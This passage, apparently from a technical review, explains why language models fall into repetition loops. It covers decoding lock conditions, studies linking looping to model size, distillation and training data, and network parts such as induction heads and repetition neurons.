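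The first two entries for pure sampling are 0.999^100 and 0.99^100. At a per-token probability of 0.99, the loop lasts about nine more copies on average, and at 0.999 it lasts about a hundred. Top-p sampling at 0.9 raises both probabilities to 1.

In the last row, the loop token has a probability of only 0.40 at every step. A sampling decoder would almost certainly leave within the first copy, but a greedy decoder never leaves, because it always picks the most probable token and the rival has only 0.35. It could escape only if a rival became more probable than the loop token somewhere in the unit. Self-reinforcement usually makes that less likely, since each copy tends to raise q.

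### Why a lower temperature makes trapping easier

Users sometimes combine top-p with a temperature below 1, and the order in which the software applies them can change the lock condition. By default, llama.cpp applies top-p first. Temperature then only reweights the remaining tokens, so the lock condition stays the same. The transformers library applies temperature first, which raises the leading token's probability before the top-p cutoff is applied.

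With a single rival, temperature T raises the odds q / (1 − q) to the power 1/T. Top-p at 0.9 then removes the rival if the new odds are at least 9 to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, this happens when the original odds are at least 9^0.7, or about 4.66, which corresponds to a q of about 0.823.

This threshold is enough for a lock however the remaining probability is divided. When several tokens share the remainder, a lower q can be enough. For example, if q is 0.80, one rival has 0.10 and ten others have 0.01 each, the temperature step raises the loop token to about 0.93. Top-p at 0.9 then keeps only the loop token, whereas at temperature 1 it would also have kept the rival.

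### How often real models lock

Chen and Wang applied the conditions to the same eleven models whose reinforcement curves they had measured. They tested 150 loop units per model, which now included dialogue lines, list items and code as well as sentences, and again repeated each unit up to 200 times. They counted a unit as locked only if every position stayed locked through the last ten copies. The share of locked units ranged from 71% to 100% across the models under top-p 0.9 and was zero under pure sampling.

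The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the average chance that a loop with three copies already in the context would continue to the end of the measured run under top-p 0.9.

| Model | Locked, top-p 0.9 | Locked, min-p 0.1 | Locked, temperature 0.7 then top-p 0.9 | Chance of surviving from three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 71% | 85% | 89% | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen 7B | 88% | 91% | 95% | 0.001 |
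| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 97% | 100% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 99% | 100% | 0.70 |

The experiment's results don't include separate figures for greedy decoding. A token with a probability of at least 0.9 is always the top choice, so every unit locked under top-p 0.9 is also locked under greedy decoding, and the greedy figures must be at least as high as those in the first column.

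Locks take time to form because a single weak position is enough to let the model leave the loop. The typical token had a probability above 0.9 from the first repetition onwards, but it took 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model, for half of the sentences to be locked at every position.

This delay explains why the last column differs so much from the others. The experiment supplied the copies, so it could produce a lock that a freely sampling model would rarely reach. Gemma-2-9B eventually locked on 95% of the units, but a loop that had reached three copies had only about one chance in 800 of continuing to the end. That fits the model's loop rate of only 1% on structured prompts.

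Long loops can also occur without a lock. When Chen and Wang removed top-p and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, nothing could lock, but 53 of Qwen3-4B's 360 structured outputs and 40 of Llama-3.1-8B's still looped to the 3,000-token limit. The counts were 59 and 54 with the recommended settings, and 24 and 0 at temperature 1. For these two models, the low temperature therefore accounts for more of the long loops than top-p does.

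The survival product shows why. Suppose q is 0.99 at every step and one rival token has the remaining probability. At temperature 1, the chance of staying in the loop for 3,000 tokens is about 1 in 10 trillion. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises q to about 0.9995 and the chance to 24%.

Zekri and colleagues found a comparable effect in a model with two tokens and fourteen possible contexts. The starting context stopped mattering after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it still mattered after a million steps.

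### Endless output from a model that would stop

Removing tokens this way can also remove the end token. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) calls a model consistent if it gives zero probability to text that never ends. Many networks meet this condition because their internal numbers stay within fixed bounds, which limits how far the end token's logit can fall below the others. The end token's probability therefore has a minimum above zero. If that minimum is 1%, the chance of writing 1,000 tokens without stopping is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

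A decoder that removes tokens can undo this guarantee. Welleck and colleagues prove this by constructing a small network that gives the end token a negative logit and every other token a positive one. The end token always ranks last but keeps some probability, so pure sampling eventually picks it. A decoder that always drops at least the lowest-ranked token never picks it. The theorem covers greedy decoding, beam search, top-p sampling and top-k sampling (which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens).

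The constructed network is artificial, so the team also tested trained ones. They gave two older types of network the first ten tokens of Wikipedia passages and let them write up to 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training passage. Greedy decoding failed to stop in 12.35% of cases with the simpler network and 1.53% with an LSTM, a design better at retaining earlier information. Pure sampling from the same networks always stopped. With a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text, 37.91% of greedy outputs reached a limit of 500 tokens. Because that limit is lower, the GPT-2 result is weaker evidence that the outputs would never have ended.

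In a second version of GPT-2, Welleck and colleagues changed the output formula so that the end token's probability rises at every step and eventually exceeds every other token's. All the greedy outputs then stopped before the length limit, but the model's perplexity on real text worsened from 20.92 to 27.25. The change didn't prevent repetition. An LSTM with the same modification wrote "of the Order" over and over in a biography before it stopped.

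### What the equations leave out

The survival product applies only to loops that repeat an exact unit. In a soft loop the numbering changes with each line, and in a doom loop the model keeps rewording the same point, so researchers can't write out the context in advance. The lock conditions still apply to any single step, but they aren't enough to calculate the lifetime of the whole loop.

Like the reinforcement curves, the equations only describe a loop that has already begun. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) proposes one explanation of how loops start, based on words that many other words lead into.

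Loops in the smaller models were no harder to leave than those in the larger ones, at least under top-p 0.9. Among the Qwen3 models, a loop's average chance of surviving from three copies was 0.27 at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.37 at 4 billion and 0.70 at 8 billion. Gemma-2-2B also locked on fewer units than Gemma-2-9B. If small models loop more often, the more likely reason is that they enter loops more often.

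## Why small models repeat more: comparisons and training experiments

A small model may start more loops because it runs out of correct things to write sooner. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families for more facts than exist. These models are now old, but the Pythia family is still unusually good for comparing model sizes because its developers trained all eight sizes on the same data in the same way.

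The main test had 95 questions, none with more than 15 correct answers, and every prompt asked for 25 answers. One prompt began a numbered list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five colours. The models used greedy decoding. The researchers marked the first appearance of each answer as correct or invented, and every later appearance as a repetition.

Small Pythia models mainly repeated answers they had already given. Larger ones gave more correct answers and repeated less, but they also made up more answers. When the prompt didn't specify 25 answers, larger models still repeated less than small ones (9.7 answers per list versus 16.4) and made up more (6.2 versus 2.9), so asking for 25 wasn't the only cause of the difference.

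The same shift happened during training at a fixed model size. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself. Later versions of the model repeated less and gave more answers of both other kinds. Training a model to follow instructions had a similar effect, except in Llama 3 70B, which often ended its list early instead. Repetition therefore depends on how much a model has learned, which is only partly determined by its size.

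Models that repeated less were not necessarily more accurate. In another test, the prompts asked for works by people who don't exist, so every answer was wrong. Invented answers made up about 15% of the output from Pythia models below 1 billion parameters, and over 30% from larger ones.

### The order reverses within a single answer

Stronger models tend to invent answers where weaker ones repeat themselves, but within a single long list, a model moves from invention to repetition. Pythia-12B usually gave its correct answers first, then invented some, and then repeated itself. Ivgi and colleagues found this order far more often than chance would produce, in every combination of model and question set they tested. Part of the order is unavoidable, since a model can't repeat an answer it hasn't yet given, but that doesn't explain why correct answers come before invented ones. The constellation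 list that ended up repeating Volans followed a similar course.

Ordinary prose also became more repetitive as it got longer. The researchers had models write biographies and divided the number of different tokens by the total. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically scored 0.7 to 0.8, while the weaker models' biographies fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

At higher sampling temperatures, Pythia-12B repeated fewer answers but invented more, and it gave fewer correct ones. Correct answers fell because sampling can miss the most likely token. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling at temperature 1 misses it 49% of the time. Plausible false entries in a list are also much harder for a user to spot than repeated ones.

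These tests are better evidence for the order than for its cause. The researchers attribute both repetition and invention to missing knowledge, but they chose questions that would expose gaps in knowledge and didn't measure uncertainty inside the models. Repeating an answer in a list of 25 is also a milder failure than a loop that runs to the length limit.

### Loop rates on contest mathematics

Pipis and colleagues measured the more severe kind of loop. They gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with no penalty for repeating tokens. The table shows loop rates at temperature 0 for six of the models.

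| Family | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations of Qwen | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, with its teacher QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% |

The DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Llama 8B looped in 54% of its answers, Phi-4-reasoning in 43% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus in 45%. Loop rates fell in all models as the temperature rose. The pattern by size and the gap between student and teacher also appeared on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

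Distillation trains a smaller student model on text that a larger teacher wrote. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned to reproduce the probabilities of its teacher, QwQ-32B, exactly, it would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B does. The researchers therefore attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. QwQ-32B is much larger than its student and was also trained differently, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. Comparing the two OpenThinker3 students is a better test of size because they share a teacher, and the smaller one looped three times as often.

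Models also looped more often on harder problems. For each model, the researchers ranked the 15 problems in each contest by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared the five easiest with the five hardest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 13% of its answers to the easy problems and 51% of its answers to the hard ones.

They also tested whether the student's text would make the teacher loop. They took the student's answer to the problem about pairs of letters, cut it off just before the final loop, and had both models continue it with greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped, but none of the teacher's did, and one version reached the correct answer. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 which ones contained a useful insight. It identified 34 from the teacher and one from the student.

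The teacher did no better than the student when it started inside a loop. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the student got stuck rewriting the same few sums. When the teacher continued from that point with greedy decoding, all five attempts looped as well. This is only one example, but it fits the survival measurements, in which larger models escaped loops no more easily than smaller ones. Larger models seem to repeat less because they enter fewer loops.

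### How a hard step turns into a loop

Imperfect learning could simply produce wrong answers. Pipis and colleagues give a mathematical reason why it can produce loops instead.

Suppose the teacher's text contains n equally common kinds of situation. Each kind has its own useful next step, such as the right move in a proof, which the teacher takes with probability 1 − p. With probability p, the teacher instead takes an easy step that is available in every situation, such as going back to the beginning.

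Now suppose the student can't tell the situations apart. It has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the useful ones. Standard training adjusts these to minimise the average loss:

loss = −p × ln(q₀) − ((1 − p) / n) × (ln(q₁) + … + ln(qₙ))

The probabilities must add up to one. Under that condition, the loss is lowest when each one equals the overall frequency of its step in the training text:

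q₀ = p, and every useful step gets (1 − p) / n

If the teacher takes the useful step 70% of the time, it restarts the other 30%. A student that cannot tell five useful steps apart splits the 70% among them, giving each a probability of 0.7 / 5 = 0.14, while restarting stays at 0.30. Greedy decoding picks the most probable single step, so the student restarts. It then reaches the same kind of situation, with the same probabilities, and restarts again.

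The five useful steps still have a combined probability of 0.70, so a sampling decoder would usually go forward, though often in the wrong direction. Greedy decoding never goes forward, because the 0.70 is split five ways and each useful step is less likely than repeating. With only two confusable steps, each would have 0.35 and greedy decoding would pick one of them. With three, each would have 0.23 and the loop would begin.

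This also suggests why reasoning models loop more than ordinary chat models. Written-out reasoning contains many restatements and fresh starts, which gives the easy step a substantial probability. In the Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 families, some chat versions rarely looped, while the reasoning versions looped often.

### The star-graph experiment

It is hard to say what counts as one step in real text, so Pipis and colleagues built an artificial task in which every step is a move on a small map. A start point leads to a junction, where five separate paths branch off to five endpoints. The model reads the start, the goal and a list of the connections, with the points numbered at random. It then writes out a walk, one point at a time.

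The training walks move one point closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Going forward is easy almost everywhere because there is only one way to go. At the junction, the model must work out which of the five paths ends at the goal, and networks of this kind are known to struggle with that choice. This setup matches the calculation above.

The researchers trained a network of about 85 million parameters on 2 million walks. With greedy decoding, many of its walks went back and forth between the start and the junction until they ran out of tokens. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. At higher temperatures it looped far less, but its accuracy rose only to about 20%. The training walks never went down a wrong path, so the model learned to take the same path again after every restart.

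In another version, the training walks included exploration. At the junction, they took the correct path 50% of the time, one of the other four paths 20% of the time, and went back to the start the remaining 30%. Greedy decoding still almost never reached the goal, but sampling at temperature 1 reached it in 72% of cases. With shorter paths, which make the right choice easier to learn, the same network rarely looped and was nearly always correct.

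In a further test, one in every thousand training walks was a deliberate loop that went back and forth between the start and the junction without end. A model trained on this data behaved normally at first, but each return to the junction raised the probability of another, until it was close to one. In this task, very little repetition in the training data was enough to produce self-reinforcement.

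### Shrinking the network

Pipis and colleagues also used the short-path version to test the effect of size directly. They made the task slightly harder by using a larger set of point numbers, then trained networks with 12, 2 and 1 layers on it in the same way.

| Network | Returns to the start per greedy walk | Accuracy, temperatures 0 to 1 | Average probability of returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, 85 million parameters | 0 | nearly 100% | 0.29 |
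| 2 layers, 14 million | 10 | 28% to 35% | 0.36 |
| 1 layer, 7 million | 53 | 6% to 15% | 0.53 |

This experiment is the clearest evidence that a lack of capacity can cause loops, because it keeps the training recipe and the task the same. No such control exists for the commercial model families. But the networks are tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show at what size a real model would stop looping on a given task.

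The last column also differs from the calculation. A student that only confuses the useful steps should return to the start with probability 0.30, as the teacher does, but the smallest network did so with probability 0.53. The researchers suspect that small networks learn common, simple patterns first and overuse them. They saw similar overuse in the large network early in its training.

### Loops from small errors that persist

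A model can also loop when no step is hard. In another set of training walks, the path at the junction was picked at random from five, each with a probability of 0.2. A walk that reached the wrong endpoint went back to the start and tried again. The trained network learned these probabilities closely, but small errors made one path slightly more probable than the others, so greedy decoding favoured it.

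The model's top-ranked path stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. If the errors changed at each visit, the model would still take different paths. Self-reinforcement could explain this consistency, since the model has just taken the top-ranked path. But the second-ranked path, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same in 60% of cases, so the errors must also persist for some other reason.

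With greedy decoding, the model walked down its most-used path about 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At every higher temperature the researchers tried, it walked down that path about twice and reached the goal in about 99% of cases. The researchers also removed the loops by making the training walks slightly favour untried paths. Greedy decoding then always reached the goal without trying any path twice.

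OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on the problem about numbers divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake, identified the resulting contradiction and started again.

The two causes can combine. In a version with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path half the time and split the other half among four wrong ones, so each of those had a probability of 0.125. A student that can't identify the correct path can still recognise the wrong one it has just tried, because that path is now in its context. It gives this path its usual 0.125 and spreads the remaining 0.875 over the other nine, or about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding then picks the path that just failed, because it has the highest probability. In the experiment, the network went down its most-used path 17 times on average and reached the goal in 15% of cases.

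### Why a higher temperature leaves answers too long

A higher temperature breaks these loops by letting the decoder pick steps other than the most probable one, but it doesn't change what the model has learned. In the exploring version of the first task, a perfect student would take the correct path on half of its visits to the junction. A student that can't tell the five paths apart divides their combined probability of 0.7 equally, so it takes the correct path on only 14% of visits, or about one in seven.

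The trained network's walks were also too long, by a slightly smaller factor. At temperature 1 they averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect student. When small persistent errors were the only problem, the excess disappeared and both averaged about 30 tokens. Temperature therefore works well only when the student is nearly right, not when it lacks the necessary skill.

Real models show the same excess length. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote longer answers than QwQ-32B. Raising the temperature to stop the loops may therefore still leave many unproductive tokens.

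### What the artificial task leaves open

The maps show that hard steps and persistent errors can each produce loops, but not how often they do so in practice. A real model has no fixed list of possible next steps, and it can word the same step in many ways. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the probability of every step in real reasoning, or separate several causes acting at once. Their evidence that the mechanisms operate in a real model comes from close study of two answers by one student model, with GPT-5 judging the progress.

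The task also shows that small size isn't always the cause of looping. In the version with long paths, the 85-million-parameter network had enough capacity to represent the correct solution, but training didn't find it. A larger network trained in the same way might loop just as much.

Earlier versions of the paper report different numbers because the researchers had padded short training examples incorrectly. They later retrained the affected networks, and the main conclusions still held. The error didn't affect the tests on real models.

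### How much of the difference comes from size

How a model is trained can matter more than its size. In the AIME results, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation looped in 37% of its answers, compared with 30% for OpenThinker3-1.5B. Rates also differed between models of the same size, at 30% and 76% for the 1.5-billion-parameter models. Retraining can also reduce loops without changing a model's size, as Liquid AI's method did with Qwen3.5-4B.

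Models in the same family can also differ in training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which compares the Mellum2 language model with Qwen models, found that the reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B often kept reasoning without end, while larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably. The report suggests that the smallest versions may have missed a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own attempts and receives rewards for good ones. This is still a guess, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which did receive some reinforcement learning, looped about as often as the version without it.

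*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the link between model size and repetition. It introduces 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logic puzzles with many steps, and reports no significant correlation between looping and model size. It counts number loops, in which digits repeat, separately from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The table gives the results for two model families at a temperature of 0.6.

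| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |

The flat totals for Qwen3 combine two opposite trends. As model size increased, statement loops, which resemble the loops in the AIME study, became less common in both families, but number loops became more common in Qwen3.

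The number loops are also harder to interpret. Duan and colleagues counted any run of repeating digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop, reasoning that no problem required more than 500 digits. But one of the problems they print is to calculate the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which would count as a loop if the model writes each digit as one token. If larger models complete more of these calculations, some of their apparent loops may be correct answers.

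The open models in this study also ran with a mild repetition penalty, a decoding rule that lowers the scores of tokens already used. This may have suppressed loops in some models more than in others. Still, distillation doesn't always increase looping. A Qwen3-8B model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 looped on 15% of the problems, about half the rate of the ordinary Qwen3-8B.

Difficulty is another confound, because the same problem is harder for a smaller model. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped four times as often on problems it found hard, so some of the gap between large and small models may arise because small models can solve fewer of the problems. A fairer test would give each model different problems, chosen so that the models solve them equally often. Outside these experiments, quantisation also complicates the comparison, since reducing weights to the same number of bits tends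 to harm small models more.

### Current small models

Very small reasoning models can still fail on almost every problem. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B on 500 mathematics problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, the model reached the limit on 92% of the problems and answered 8% correctly. At temperature 1, it reached the limit on 80% and answered 20% correctly. Takehi and colleagues had earlier found almost the same figures at 0.6. Some answers that reached the limit may have been long without looping, but the developer's documentation warns that this model is especially prone to loops when it reasons.

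With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave 256 answers to four easy prompts without reaching the limit once, and the typical answer was about 500 tokens long. With reasoning on, 39% of answers reached the limit. That run used a higher temperature, which normally reduces looping, so temperature is unlikely to explain the difference.

In the study by Takehi and colleagues, Gemma 3 270M, a third of the size, reached the limit in only 8.5% of its answers. It solved only about 7% of the mathematics problems, so most of its failures were wrong answers, not loops. Small size alone therefore doesn't make a model loop. The worst results come from a small model that has learned to produce long reasoning but often can't complete it.

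A slightly larger current model looped much less than that on ordinary prompts. Under recommended sampling settings, Chen and Wang found loops in 78 of 500 outputs from Qwen3-4B (16%) and 9 of 200 from the newer Qwen3.6-35B (4.5%). They ran the larger model at about 4 bits per weight and the smaller one at 8, so higher precision can't explain why the larger model looped less, though its newer training might.

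### Larger models that still loop

A larger model can loop more than a smaller one on prompts that expose gaps in its knowledge. Lazaridis and colleagues ran eight list-writing prompts eight times on each of the four Gemma 4 models. They then tested the models again with different random seeds on six prompts, four of which were reworded versions of earlier ones.

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Second test, both modes |
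|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 6 of 64 | 7 of 64 | 6 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6 of 64 | 8 of 64 | 18 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 of 64 | 4 of 64 | 9 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 of 64 | 1 of 64 | 13 of 96 |

The largest model had the highest looping rate with reasoning on and the lowest with it off. On the prompt about episodes of *The Wire*, it looped in five of eight runs with reasoning and in none without. The researchers chose these prompts to provoke loops, so they don't represent ordinary use, and eight runs per prompt give only rough rates.

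Commercial models from 2025 also looped on the problems Duan and colleagues designed, though less often than most open ones. With reasoning on, the rates were 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1, 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23.4% for MiMo-V2-Flash. Nearly all of the Claude and Gemini loops were number loops, so the doubts about that measure apply to their rates too.

Lazaridis and colleagues also saw doom loops in the two largest Gemma models, with limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and these are less likely to be counting errors. They suspect that the models can't recall the disputed fact precisely enough to settle on it, although their experiments don't prove this. If they are right, more parameters would help only when they supply the missing fact.

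## Where the habit of copying comes from: training data and network parts

Missing knowledge and errors in learning can explain why a model gets stuck at a hard step, but not why it then copies its own text so readily. Researchers disagree about where this habit comes from. Some trace it to the large amount of repetition in the training text. Others have found individual parts of the trained network that help with the copying.

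### Words that many other words lead into

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* traces repetition to language itself. The analysis centres on a word's inflow, which is the sum of its probabilities of coming next after each other word. Suppose "the" follows "in" with probability 0.3, "of" with 0.4 and "on" with 0.35 (the numbers are invented). These three words alone contribute 1.05 to its inflow. The probabilities leading out of any one word add up to at most one, so the average inflow across a vocabulary can't exceed one, and "the" is already above average. According to the theory, text keeps returning to high-inflow words, and each return is a chance to repeat the words that followed last time.

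The calculation uses a simplified model in which each word depends only on the one before it:

R = the sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of tr(B^(2k)) ÷ m^k

B is the table of probabilities that one word follows another, and m is the average number of words that can follow. B^(2k) gives the probability of getting from any word to any other in 2k steps, and its trace, tr, is the sum of the probabilities of ending on the starting word. The exponent is 2k because a loop of k words has to run twice before anything repeats. Under greedy decoding, only one word can follow each word, so m is 1 and R can become infinite.

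The proof doesn't fully support the theory's conclusion. It gives an upper limit on R that rises with inflow, but a higher limit only allows more repetition and doesn't show that it happens. The extension to real language models also assumes that their departures from the simple table are random and average out to zero, but self-reinforcement is a departure that pushes in the same direction with every copy.

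The researchers also tried merging high-inflow pairs, such as "involved in", into single tokens. In a model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled at a tuned temperature, the share of words belonging to a repeated pair fell from 41% to 29%. But the sample they print still has a battalion joining the same military operation in four consecutive sentences, with little changing except the month.

### Training on more and less repetitive text

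Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, directly varied how repetitive the training text was. They took five collections, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and scientific papers, and sorted the text in each by its share of repeated two-word sequences. They then split each collection into six parts of equal length and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text under greedy decoding. Their output was over ten times as repetitive as their training text.

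Sorting texts by repetition probably also sorts them by subject and style, so this result alone doesn't isolate the cause. A second experiment kept each collection whole and changed which context the model could use during training. Language models use context through attention heads. At each position, a head scores the tokens so far, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and computes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. Li and colleagues hid 60% of the repeated phrases from the heads, so the model had to predict the text without them. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

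The table shows the share of repeated two-word runs in greedy output.

| Training text | Standard training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated phrases hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47% | 38% | 10% | 4% |
| Court opinions | 52% | 39% | 10% | 3% |
| Web pages | 74% | 63% | 25% | 5% |

This is strong evidence that learning from repeated phrases produces much of the repetition in these models. But the training text was the same in every column, and the columns differed in whether the network could learn to use earlier copies of a phrase. The result therefore fits equally well with the explanation that parts of the network copy earlier text.

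Hiding the repeats also made the model worse at predicting real text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 22.0 to 28.3, compared with 23.5 for the random control. To see how the repeats helped, the researchers examined 300 repeated word pairs from Wikipedia. Almost half were grammatical, about a quarter were tied to the article's subject, and the rest occurred because the language has few other ways to say the same thing. Hiding the earlier mention noticeably lowered the model's probability for the subject words but hardly affected the others. Models therefore seem to learn copying because it helps them predict words tied to a text's subject.

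Li and colleagues argue that the high-inflow theory is a special case of their own. Merging all high-inflow pairs lowered repetition from 47% to 42%. Merging only the pairs that also repeated within a passage lowered it to 44%, while affecting about a quarter as many words. Merging an equal number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs raised repetition to 52%.

A similar test of another method is less convincing. During training, that method discourages the model from predicting words already in the context, and it cut repetition from 47% to 12%. Applying it only to repeated words cut repetition to 18%, and applying it to the same number of randomly chosen words cut it to 23%. Choosing the repeated words helped, but the random selection already achieved most of the drop.

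The training text still matters in larger models. Before any further training, 48% of the pairs in Llama 2 7B's output were repeats. Training it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers in which 5.5% of pairs repeat, lowered this to 15%. Training it instead on instructions built from Wikipedia, in which 10.3% repeat, raised it to 54%. The two sets also differ in content, so repetition in the training text may not explain the whole gap. Making the model bigger helped less. In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself often.

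### How an induction head copies

The best-known network part that copies is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) illustrates it with the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e". When the model has read the first eight letters, "a b c d e c d e", the head finds the earlier "e" and raises the probability that the ninth letter will be "c".

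1. The current token is "e", which has occurred once before, in fifth place.
2. The head gives a high score to the sixth place, just after that earlier "e". To find it, the head needs a record at each place of which token came before, and a head in an earlier layer can supply this.
3. Softmax turns the high score into a large weight, so the head mostly collects information about the token in sixth place, "c".
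4. This information raises the logit of "c", and greedy decoding writes "c" if it now has the highest logit.

The current token is now "c". It has occurred twice before, both times followed by "d", so the head makes "d" more likely. The next step makes "e" more likely, and then the cycle begins again with one more earlier copy to match.

A simplified calculation shows how one repeat can grow into many. Suppose the head gives a score of 3 to every place that follows an earlier copy of the current token, and 0 to all others. Each match then has about 20 (e^3) times the weight of any other place. In a context of 100 tokens with one match, the match receives 17% of the head's attention. Ten more copies of a three-token phrase make 11 matches among 130 tokens, and those matches together receive 65%. After a hundred copies the share is 87%, and it cannot exceed 91% because two thirds of the tokens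 in the loop don't match. The share rises quickly and then levels off, much like the measured self-reinforcement curves, although in a real model the scores would change too.

The same behaviour is useful when the context contains something the model never saw in training. If a letter introduces a Dr Quillfeather, an induction head can supply the surname the next time "Dr" appears. Copying patterns from the context also helps the model follow an invented format when the prompt gives several worked examples. Removing every induction head would therefore damage the model's ability to use new names and formats.

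### Neurons and features that respond to repetition

Each layer of the network also has a feed-forward part made of thousands of neurons, each of which produces a number called its activation. Hiraoka and Inui looked for neurons that become more active when text repeats. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They then compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition started with its average over the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons showed a large increase, mostly in the last layer, with a second group in the middle of the network. The strongest grew more active as the repetition went on.

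To test whether the chosen neurons help cause repetition or only respond to it, the researchers took 100 new repetitive texts per model and set those neurons to zero from the point where each repetition began. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, which was more than zeroing randomly chosen neurons did. They estimate that the chosen neurons account for about 30% of the problem.

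They also added 1 to the neurons' activations while the models wrote text that had not been repetitive. This made more texts repetitive than doing the same to random neurons, though that caused plenty of repetition too. In one example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons encourage copying from the context and don't simply favour words that are easy to repeat.

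These neurons and induction heads are only loosely linked. In Gemma-2B, both were common in some of the same layers, but in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B their positions matched poorly.

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, searched for features instead. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set:

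activations ≈ constant + f₁ × w₁ + f₂ × w₂ + …

Each w is a fixed direction for one feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. Adding a multiple of one w to the activations strengthens its feature.

The researchers chose layers by giving the models inputs such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" and measuring how much each layer favoured another "Jack" over "Jackson". They then strengthened the features in the chosen layers one at a time and labelled a feature a repetition feature if strengthening it made the output repetitive enough. In GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, these features were mainly in the middle and final layers, like the repetition neurons.

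The researchers selected the features because strengthening them caused repetition, so that effect isn't independent evidence about natural loops. They also found that switching the features off reduced repetition without harming the models' performance, which is more informative.

### Natural loops and prompted copying

Text that already repeats may trigger a different process in a model from the one that starts a loop in ordinary writing. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared the two in Pythia models. They gave each model the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. The output repeated in 82% of cases. For each repeated phrase, they made a second prompt containing only that phrase written twice. Both prompts led to the same repeated output, so any difference inside the model couldn't be due to different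 output.

Pythia-1.4B gave the repeated text in natural loops a high probability from the first repetition. With the artificial prompts, the probabilities started much lower and rose steeply over the first few copies. Part of this gap may be a selection effect, since the natural prompts were chosen because they led to loops.

The researchers also estimated which token each attention head favoured. Two heads supported both the natural loops and the artificially prompted ones. In the natural loops, their support did not peak until the context held two copies of the phrase, and then it weakened. Another head strongly supported only the natural loops, and a fourth only the prompted ones. Most heads contributed a little to the natural loops, but with the artificial prompts some heads increasingly favoured leaving the loop.

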